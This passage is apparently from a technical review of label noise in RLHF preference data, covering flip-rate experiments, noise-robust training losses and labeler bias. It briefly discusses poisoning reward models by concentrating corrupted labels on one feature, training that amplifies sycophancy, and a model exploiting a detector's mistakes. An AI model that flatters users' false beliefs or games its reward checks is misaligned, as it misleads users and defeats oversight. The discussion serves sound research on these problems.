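| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | – |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Accuracy fell to chance when half the labels were flipped, so the 17.4 points are the model's whole advantage over guessing. With 30% of the labels flipped, the model lost only a quarter of that advantage.

The last column compares each reward model with one trained on the original labels. At a 10% flip rate, the two models disagreed on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because most of the changes offset each other, with about 6.1% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same labels would also disagree on some pairs, but Wu does not report how many, so it is hard to say how much of the 11.3% the flips caused.

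Accuracy holds up partly because these datasets contain more labels than a reward model needs. For close pairs, flipping a share f of the labels reduces the information in each one to about (1 − 2f)² of its original value. At a 30% flip rate, about 16% of the information remains, so the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF carry about as much information as 26,000 unflipped ones. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, is enough to reach over 95% of full accuracy. The remaining information falls to about 4% at a 40% flip rate and 1% at 45%, which helps explain why accuracy holds up for so long and then collapses.

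Redundancy can't be the full explanation, though. PKU-SafeRLHF needs at least half of its data to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, yet it was more robust to flipped labels than HH-RLHF with three of the four base models.

### Margins shrink faster

Reward margins have no such protection, because more data doesn't restore them. Recall that random flips multiply a win rate's distance from one half by (1 − 2f). When the true gap g between two responses is small, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a win rate of about 1/2 + g/4, so flipping multiplies the gap by the same factor:

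fitted gap ≈ (1 − 2f) × true gap

A small gap therefore halves when 25% of labels are flipped, however many labels there are. Larger gaps halve sooner:

| True gap | Flip rate that halves it |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 2 | 19.7% |
| 3 | 14.9% |
| 4 | 10.5% |

Wu measured the average reward margin on the test pairs at each flip rate, then fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate the flip rate at which the margin halved. This rate was 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

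The DeBERTa result is roughly what the arithmetic predicts for a model with typical gaps between 2 and 3. The Gemma result is harder to explain, since flipping 25% of the labels should be enough to halve a gap of any size. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. But the study tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends on the shape of the assumed curve. The two base models differ in design and learning rate as well as size. One pass through the data may also have left Gemma's scores some way from their best fit, in which case the formula wouldn't apply exactly.

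HH-RLHF already contained errors before anyone flipped its labels on purpose. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong and describes the flips as coming on top of these errors. The two rates don't simply add, because flipping a wrong label makes it right. If 15% of labels are wrong and an experimenter flips 20% at random, 29% end up wrong, not 35%. For small gaps, the existing errors don't affect the halving point, because flipping a fraction f of the labels multiplies whatever gap remains by (1 − 2f).

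The drift toward 50% that Shen and colleagues saw in predicted probabilities is the same shrinkage. It also reduced calibration error, the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it turns out to be right. On UltraFeedback, calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped, because the reward models had been overconfident and the flips reduced their confidence. Lower calibration error does not necessarily make a reward model more useful, since a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have no calibration error but could not tell which response was better.

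### What the trained language model loses

Accuracy and margins matter mainly because they affect the language model. Gao and colleagues skipped the reward model, trained language models with DPO, and measured the results. They first fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on either summaries of Reddit posts or helpful dialogue. The fine-tuned model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers randomly grouped these into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on human preferences for the same task, determined the correct winner of each pair.

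They then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws the winner with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A "temperature" setting makes the choices more or less erratic.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total, as an imperfect AI judge might.

They varied the rate of each kind of noise from 5% to 50%, trained on the labels, and used the gold reward model to compare the new model's responses with the starting model's. Each result is an average of five to ten runs.

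Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are meaningless, it lost more often than it won. A stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

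According to the paper's abstract, 10 extra percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but that applies only to the steep end of the curve. Gao and colleagues put the noise in real preference data at 20–40%, which is mostly on the gentler part. Their settings also show how much noise the Bradley-Terry model produces on its own. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the gold model's scores unchanged, about 21% of summary labels and 29% of dialogue labels would disagree with the gold ranking.

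Wu tested best-of-N selection. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Reward models trained on corrupted labels each selected the response they scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored those selections. The gain from selection was 0.335 points with no flips. It shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%.

The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels with half their winners swapped at random contain no information about quality. Wu also stresses that every reward model, even that one, gave its chosen responses higher scores as N grew, and calls this an "illusion of optimization". This was also inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores is on average larger than the highest of eight, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. The decline between the extremes is more informative, but it is hard to interpret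 because the grader learned from the same human labels, errors included, as the models it graded. The test therefore measures how far selection moved away from the original reward model rather than from what people want.

More data can make up for some of the noise. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When they replaced the error-free labels with Bradley-Terry draws, 33.6% of which disagreed with the gold ranking, the growth kept the same form, but the fit explained about 95–96% of the variation, down from 99%.

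A good fit describes only the shape of the curve. Each curve had its own starting level and slope, so noise could have lowered the gain at every dataset size without worsening the fit. In their theory, this kind of growth also takes more data to appear when labels are noisy.

### Replaced labels and graded labels

Some experimenters replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them, and the two procedures are easy to confuse. Replacing half of a set of binary labels with coin tosses flips only a quarter of all the labels, because half of the new labels match the old ones.

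In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 after replacing some preference labels with random ones. The labels use a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better", and the training method also learns how large a score gap each level represents. A random replacement reverses the preference 3/7 of the time, keeps the winner 3/7 of the time and produces a tie 1/7 of the time. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses about 21% of preferences and turns about 7% into ties. Correct preferences then outnumber reversed ones by 50 percentage points, the same margin that flipping 25% of binary labels would leave.

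| Labels replaced at random | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Once converted to flip rates, these results follow the familiar pattern of a slow decline and then a collapse. Without the conversion, the model might seem far more robust than Wu's, since it scores 75.7% at "50% corruption" while Wu's smaller reward model does no better than chance.

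Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one level up or down with equal probability. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6%. They credit the method's ability to absorb systematic bias, but these shifts had no consistent direction and so introduced no such bias. A simpler explanation is that a one-level shift can never reverse a preference. At most it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

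Small differences between these scores may be due to chance. The score on reasoning questions rose from 72.6% to 88.1% when the share of shifted labels went from 75% to 100%, and extra noise is unlikely to have caused the increase.

### Does it matter which labels are wrong?

Labelers are more likely to choose the worse response when the two are close in quality. Random flips are equally likely on every pair, so they imitate real mistakes poorly if it matters which pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues found that it didn't matter, because their three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate, even though two of them, stochastic and Gaussian noise, concentrate errors on close pairs.

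Gao and colleagues also trained on the data after removing the pairs whose responses had the closest gold-model scores. When they removed over half the data this way, performance improved for stochastic and Gaussian noise because this also removed many of the wrong labels. Performance didn't improve for random noise, which is equally common on clear pairs. Developers couldn't filter this precisely because they have no gold model to identify the close pairs.

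Wu reached a very different conclusion by choosing which labels to flip based on their margins. Wu trained one set of reward models with labels flipped on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins, and another with labels flipped on the 30% with the highest. Wu reports that the low-margin flips nearly destroyed the signal in both base models, while the high-margin flips left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, low-margin flips changed the preferred response on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. High-margin flips changed it on 23%, close to the 20% from flipping 30% of labels at random.

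Wu's result is surprising, because simple arithmetic points the other way. Imagine that a reward model only has to learn that more of a certain quality is better. The differences in quality between responses follow a bell curve, and every label is correct until someone corrupts it. At the start of training, each label pushes the model in proportion to the difference in that pair, in the right direction if the label is correct and in the wrong direction if not. The total push with 30% wrong labels, compared with none, would be:

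| Where the 30% of wrong labels are | Remaining push in the right direction |
|---|---|
| The closest pairs | 86% |
| Mostly on close pairs, following Bradley-Terry probabilities | 58% |
| Spread at random | 40% |
| The clearest pairs | −17% |

In this simplified case, flipping the labels on the closest pairs has little effect, while flipping them on the clearest pairs teaches the model the wrong order. Wu's result therefore needs an explanation, but the calculation can't show that it is wrong, because real reward models learn many qualities at once and may learn the finer ones from close pairs.

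The way each study defined a correct label makes the results more puzzling. Gao and colleagues used a gold model to decide the right answer for every pair, so their close pairs had correct labels before any were flipped. Wu treated the human labels in HH-RLHF as correct. But when Wang and colleagues looked at pairs in that dataset with margins near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 54% of the time. If those labels are already nearly random, flipping them should change little.

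The kind of error may explain more of the difference between the two findings. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, labelers guess when two responses are equally good, but otherwise they pick the better one more often than not. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. If the original labels there were mostly right, the reward model was trained on close pairs whose labels consistently favored the worse response, which resembles a shared bias more than uncertainty. The findings could both be true if guessing on close pairs does ordinary harm and consistent reversal does much more.

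The studies also measured different things. Gao and colleagues counted how often a language model trained with DPO beat its starting point. Wu's figures of 40% and 23% are for changes in a reward model's choices, and a changed choice between two nearly equal responses counts as much as one between a good response and a terrible one. That could inflate the apparent damage from low-margin flips, but it wouldn't explain why the average margin also collapsed.

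The biggest gap is that Wu doesn't fully define margin. Wu doesn't say whose scores ranked the training pairs, or whether a large negative margin counts as low. If the ranking ignores the sign, the low-margin pairs are those with nearly equal scores, which fits Wu's description of them as close calls. If the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, they are mostly pairs in which a reward model scored the rejected response higher. Wang and colleagues flipped labels of that kind in the same dataset, and accuracy improved.

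The evidence doesn't yet support Wu's broad claim that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than errors on clear ones. An experiment could settle the question by applying both kinds of error to the same pairs, with one stated ranking and one grader. Results from random flips can't settle it, including those from tests of noise-tolerant training such as the one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, which used noise rates from 10% to 40%.

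### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

A developer who monitors only pairwise accuracy could easily miss a serious noise problem. In Wu's experiments, a 10% flip rate lowered accuracy by less than a point, which is small enough to pass for ordinary variation. Comparing one corrupted reward model with one clean one, pair by pair, was more sensitive and detected the flips 64% of the time at a 10% flip rate and every time at 20%. Comparing five of each detected them at every rate. But these tests require a reward model trained on clean labels, and a developer who had clean labels would use them for training instead of the noisy ones.

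In practice, the test labels usually come from the same labelers as the training labels and contain the same kinds of errors. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 66% of the time, and 10% of the test labels are flipped at random. Its measured accuracy would be about 63%, and the developer could not tell whether noisy labels, difficult prompts or a weak model had lowered it. A bias shared by the labelers would be even harder to spot, because it affects training and test labels alike, so learning it would raise the reward model's measured accuracy.

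The correlation between a response's length and its reward is also hard to interpret. It rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped, which Wu takes as a sign that noise makes reward models rely on superficial features. But this correlation pools responses to different prompts, so it has the weakness that Lamparth and colleagues found in pooled correlations.

Overall accuracy is least useful for detecting deliberate poisoning, where someone corrupts labels to change what a model learns. Flipping 1% of labels at random would shrink small gaps by only 2%, but an attacker can concentrate the same 1% on one narrow feature or topic where few honest labels contradict it. In the formatting experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, adding pairs that made up less than 1% of the data gave a reward model a strong preference for lists. They weren't simulating an attack,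 and they had first removed all other lists, which made the change easier. Successful poisoning would probably have a similar effect, creating a strong preference for one thing or bad behavior on a few kinds of prompt, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

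## What theory says can be corrected, and the training methods built on it

A different training loss can correct for some labeling errors without anyone identifying the bad labels. This works best for random flips at a known rate. Errors that are more common on some pairs than others are harder to correct, because the labels alone aren't enough to estimate how common they are. Removing a bias that every labeler shares requires information from outside the labels, whatever the loss function.

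### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose each label has the same probability e of naming the wrong winner. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual DPO loss L with

[(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

L(chosen, rejected) is the loss on the label as recorded, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with the label reversed. The same formula works for training a reward model.

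On average, this loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. To see why, let C be the loss on a pair's correct label and R the loss on the reversed one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the average is

(1 − e) × [(1 − e)C − eR] / (1 − 2e) + e × [(1 − e)R − eC] / (1 − 2e)

= [(1 − e)² − e²] × C / (1 − 2e) = C

The R terms cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e.

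The table shows this calculation for a flip rate of 20%, with a loss of 0.3 on the correct label and 1.3 on the reversed one. The last column shows the result for conservative DPO, an older method that adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by 1 − 2e. Wang and colleagues used that version to train reward models.

| Recorded label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Robust loss | Conservative loss |
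|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Flipped | 20% | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Only the robust loss averages 0.30. The conservative loss averages 0.62, which is what ordinary training would give if 32% of labels were flipped. The conservative loss keeps a model from becoming too confident about any one label, but it makes the shrinkage worse. With unlimited data, a true gap of 1 would be estimated as 0.57 under the ordinary loss, 0.34 under the conservative loss and 1 under the robust loss.

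The robust loss needs more data as the flip rate e rises. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that label noise increases its error by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − 2e), if the model's scores are weighted sums of fixed features and the training responses are varied enough. Error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the guarantee for clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

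The formula also has a weakness when each pair has only one label. The ordinary loss levels off near zero once the model strongly favors the recorded winner, but the robust loss keeps falling, by about a third of a unit for each unit of margin when e is 20%. Only contrary labels on similar pairs limit the margin, so a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately could widen its margins without limit.

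Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO beat both ordinary and conservative DPO on movie-review text and HH-RLHF, in experiments where they flipped some of the preference labels themselves. Their theory assumes the flip rate is known. In practice, they suggest trying several values and checking each on held-out data.

### A few large errors

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and a few are badly wrong, perhaps on purpose. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own correction δ, so that the chance of the recorded choice becomes

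P(chosen wins) = logistic(m + δ)

where m is the reward margin. A large δ explains a strange label without changing the reward model. Training charges a penalty of λ for each unit of δ, which keeps most corrections at zero. For a given reward model, the best correction is

δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − m)

With λ = 0.3, for example, any pair whose margin is below 0.85 gets a correction. If the margin is −2, δ is 2.85, which reduces the force with which the label pushes on the scores from 0.88 to 0.30. In effect, R3M caps the force of every label at λ, though a wrong label still pushes the scores the wrong way.

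Bukharin and colleagues proved that the learned reward approaches the true one as data grows, provided that the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition would hold if, for example, bad labels rose from 100 to 1,000 as the dataset grew from 10,000 labels to a million. It fails if the error rate stays fixed, even at 1%. Min and colleagues' checkers judged 13% of a random sample of HH-RLHF labels to be wrong, and nothing suggests that the rate would fall in a larger dataset.

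The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training. It sets the penalty weight so high that increasing δ always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. The best correction is therefore zero for every pair, and the method becomes ordinary training with a limit on the size of the scores. The proof shows that a few errors of limited size do little harm in a large dataset.

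The experiments are better evidence for the method. In simulated robot tasks with three kinds of injected error, R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B on two human-labeled datasets without adding any flips. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the results with the model before preference training:

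| Method | Win rate, HH-RLHF dialogue | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering out low-margin pairs | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the gains over DPO are modest but probably real. R3M gave a nonzero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. These shares depend on λ, so they aren't error rates, but Claude agreed less often with the labels that R3M had corrected.

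### Why labels don't reveal each pair's error rate

Labelers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so a correction that uses a single error rate will be too strong for some pairs and too weak for others. Ideally, a method would learn a separate error rate for each pair.

Imagine a group of very similar pairs, each with one label, in which 60% of the labels favor the more detailed response. Let p be the share that would favor it if nobody made mistakes, and e the error rate. Then

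0.60 = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds if p is 60% and there are no errors, if p is 80% and a third of the labels are wrong, or if p is 100% and 40% are wrong. Labeling more pairs of this kind makes the estimate of 60% more precise but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

Several labels on the same pair can help if the pair has a right answer and the labelers make independent mistakes. *InstanT* puts the minimum at three labels per item, which matches the number of unknowns when labelers can err at different rates in the two directions: the two error rates and the share of items whose true answer is A. Two labels per item give only two independent figures, the share of items where both labels are A and the share where they differ, and a third label adds the missing one. Researchers still have to pool many similar items, because three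 labels on one pair are far too few to estimate an error rate.

Preference datasets rarely have three labels per pair, so most methods add an assumption instead. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar items have similar error rates. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), other methods assume that the error rate has an upper limit or that errors depend on parts of the item, or they require extra information about the error rates.

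The simplest assumption, that error rates depend only on an item's true category, is still common. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) uses it to estimate error rates from noisy labels alone. In preference data, the categories are "A is better" and "B is better". If the order of the two responses is random, the assumption amounts to a single flip rate for the whole dataset.

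### Methods for errors that vary from pair to pair

Three recent methods handle varying error rates. FA-DPO predicts label flips from features of the pair, SelectiveRM leaves out labels that don't fit their surroundings, and CleanRM uses a small set of trusted labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, designed FA-DPO to estimate a flip probability e for each pair. The estimate comes from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the rewards the model currently gives them. Training begins with a warmup, in which the partly trained language model helps to fit the flip estimator before it has had time to memorize errors. After that, training alternates between the estimator and the language model. Both use the loss

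−log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the recorded choice. A label with an estimated flip probability of 50% has no effect on the language model, and above 50% the label pushes in the opposite direction.

Xu and colleagues proved that the flip estimator converges quickly to the right answer if the language model's preferences are already correct. They also proved that training recovers the correct preferences if the flip probabilities are right. Neither result shows that training will correct the preferences and the flip probabilities when both start out wrong, which is the problem the 60% example illustrates.

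The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, scored the better response higher on unaltered UltraFeedback test pairs.

| Training labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, probably because the flips were predictable. The researchers used a formula of the same type as FA-DPO's estimator to give each pair a flip probability, then flipped every pair that scored above 0.8. They made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. But a model that has learned such a rule can correct the flipped labels, and human mistakes are unlikely to be so regular.

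The row with no added flips is closer to real conditions, though GPT-4 produced those labels. In that row, FA-DPO's accuracy was almost five points higher than DPO's, but its responses were no better. They beat the starting model's responses 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, doesn't estimate error rates. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of points. The labeled responses form one set and the reward model's predictions the other. Training repeats these steps:

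1. Represent each prompt and response as a vector, using a language model that doesn't change during training.
2. Predict a reward for every response.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each label with each prediction. The cost is high if the responses differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree.
4. Find the cheapest matching that covers only a fixed share of the data.
5. Update the reward model using only the matched labels.

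A label that conflicts with the predictions for similar responses is hard to fit, so the method tends to drop it. The method works best when the share of labels it keeps is about one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs a rough idea of that rate. It also assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail if errors follow a pattern that looks like a genuine preference.

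*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the same first author, adds outside information by setting aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels. In the 60% example, if trusted labels on similar pairs favored the detailed response 80% of the time, the error rate would have to be one third. In practice, experts or repeated labeling would supply the trusted labels, which would cover about 8,000 pairs for a dataset the size of HH-RLHF.

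CleanRM labels single responses as good (1) or bad (0). For each response, a small network estimates the chance of recording a good response as bad and the chance of recording a bad one as good, and the method uses these two error rates to correct the recorded label. If both rates are 20%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33, so the corrected labels of a good response average 1 over many labels. Training again uses optimal transport, adjusting the network so that the responses and their corrected labels match the trusted set as closely as possible. The reward model then trains with a version of the robust loss that uses each response's error rates.

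Pan and colleagues tested both methods on three datasets after injecting errors that varied between responses. The scores are R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
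| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate error rates clearly helped with this kind of noise. The benefit of trusted labels is less clear, because SelectiveRM came close to TrainRef without using them. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained on the trusted 5% alone, which would show how much the other 95% contributed.

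The advantage carried over to language models trained with these rewards. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. SelectiveRM's own paper reports a smaller gain for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.727 to 0.745.

The SelectiveRM and CleanRM papers test their methods only on injected errors. Both methods also rate single responses, whereas most preference labels compare two. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work.

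### A bias that every labeler shares

Suppose each response y has a true score r(y), and every labeler unknowingly adds a bonus c when a response has some feature, such as a confident tone. Let f(y) be 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that these labelers choose A over B is

logistic([r(A) + c × f(A)] − [r(B) + c × f(B)])

Now imagine other labelers who make no mistake and really do value the feature. Their true score is s(y) = r(y) + c × f(y), so they choose A with probability

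logistic(s(A) − s(B))

The two probabilities are equal for every pair, so the two groups' choices follow the same pattern however many labels a developer collects. A loss function uses only the responses and the labels, so it produces the same reward model for both groups, although that model is right for only one of them.

With random flips, the score gaps inferred for three responses A, B and C are inconsistent, because the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C no longer equals the gap from A to C. Given enough comparisons, a statistician could work out the flip rate from this mismatch if the labelers otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A shared bonus creates no mismatch, since the biased scores fit the data perfectly.

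Trusted labels help only if the people who made them don't share the bias being corrected. Outside evidence could also come from fact-checking or from what labelers say they want, such as the comments about length that Chen and colleagues analyzed.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a shared bias toward agreement makes a language model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the learned reward. Let β be the strength of training, which is higher when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. For a given prompt, ideal training changes the rate of agreement by

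Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's own responses, and Z is the average of exp(βr), which is always positive. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(βr) than the others. For light training, this reduces to comparing average rewards:

E[r | A = 1] > E[r | A = 0]

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing response earns one point more than every correction. Training raises the agreement rate to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If the starting model never agreed, the rate would stay at zero. Under strong training, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average, because rewards are weighted exponentially.

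Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap back to the labels. For each pair of an agreeing response and a correction, they took the log odds that labelers prefer the agreeing one, then averaged these across pairs. If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average exactly when the averaged log odds are positive.

The learned reward can favor corrections even when labelers prefer agreement with a false belief in most pairs. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The average log odds of choosing agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors corrections.

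The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreement by having a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, then scoring them with public reward models. Agreeing responses earned the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. This confirms the predicted link between rewards and behavior, but the experiment didn't measure the labelers' bias, so it doesn't show that biased labels produce such rewards.

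The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer answers that share it. The crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF wrote their own prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing reward models trained on labels from prompt writers with those trained on labels from other people.

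Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief. In the example with a one-point advantage, the penalty would be one point, which keeps agreement at its original 20%. They proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing agreement from increasing. But the correction requires detecting both false beliefs and agreement with them, and preference labels don't identify either. A language model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

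### When the assumed labeler is wrong

Most of these results assume that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model apart from the error in question. Shapira and colleagues show that if they don't, the learned reward can favor corrections even when the labels lean toward agreement. To guarantee that the reward favors agreement, the lean must be large enough to outweigh the model's errors in predicting choices. If every preference probability lies between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by five percentage points on average, the average log odds of preferring the agreeing response must exceed 0.56. Preferring that response about 64% of the time in every pair would meet this condition.

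Earlier research on reward learning suggests that a better model of human error helps. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite work showing that building people's irrationality into the model can recover their goals better than assuming that they choose rationally. Their own proposal is to vary how rational the model assumes each choice to be. They add a rationality parameter ρ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

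P(A wins) = logistic(ρ × [r(A) − r(B)])

Ordinary training sets ρ to 1 for every label. When ρ is close to 0, the choice is nearly a coin toss and the label has little influence. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each label:

ρ = logistic(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ determines when ρ drops below one half, and k determines how sharply it drops.

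The judge evaluates the chosen response, not the question, so labels on the same question can get different weights. Suppose three labelers fall for a trick question and one doesn't. If all four labels have the same low weight, the biased answer still wins three to one. If the biased choices have ρ = 0.1 and the correct one has ρ = 0.9, then at equal scores the correct label has three times the influence of the other three combined. The order reverses because the judge has in effect picked the right answer.

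To test this, Horter and colleagues used questions that psychologists and AI researchers had designed to trigger known biases. One is the Linda problem, where most people rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible. The researchers didn't collect labels from people. They simulated them, with the biased answer winning three times out of four, and trained Mistral-7B:

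| Training | Correct answers on 2,900 test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, ρ = 1 | 1.8% |
| Biased labels, ρ set by the judge | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of ρ did no better than 1, and neither did random ones. The paper says the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias", but the researchers did use outside information: 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the judge where it systematically picked the wrong answer, and questions with known answers to choose k and θ.

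The results also depended on how often the judge detected each bias. Compared with training at ρ = 1, accuracy rose by over 80 points for biases it detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those it detected less than 55% of the time.

The Linda problem has a provably correct answer, so an accurate judge can show that the labelers were wrong. On a question of taste, the judge would only replace the labelers' preference with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and limit their method to biases that psychologists have studied for decades.

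## Experiments on the people who label

Deliberately flipping labels shows how errors affect a reward model, but not why people make them. Other experiments change what labelers see, such as the tone of a response, the screen layout or the question, and measure how their judgments change.

Labelers in these experiments go wrong in three ways. They miss an error in the text, they are influenced by how the question is asked, or they judge by a criterion the developer didn't intend. More time may help a labeler catch a false date, but only if the labeler cares about dates. Most of the studies collected ratings or verdicts on single responses, so they are indirect evidence of how labelers choose between two responses.

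### Missing errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. Five language models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some of these, the model had a hidden instruction to write cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex ones. Crowdworkers marked each response for seven kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves, about 60 in each style. The table shows how many responses the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

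| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

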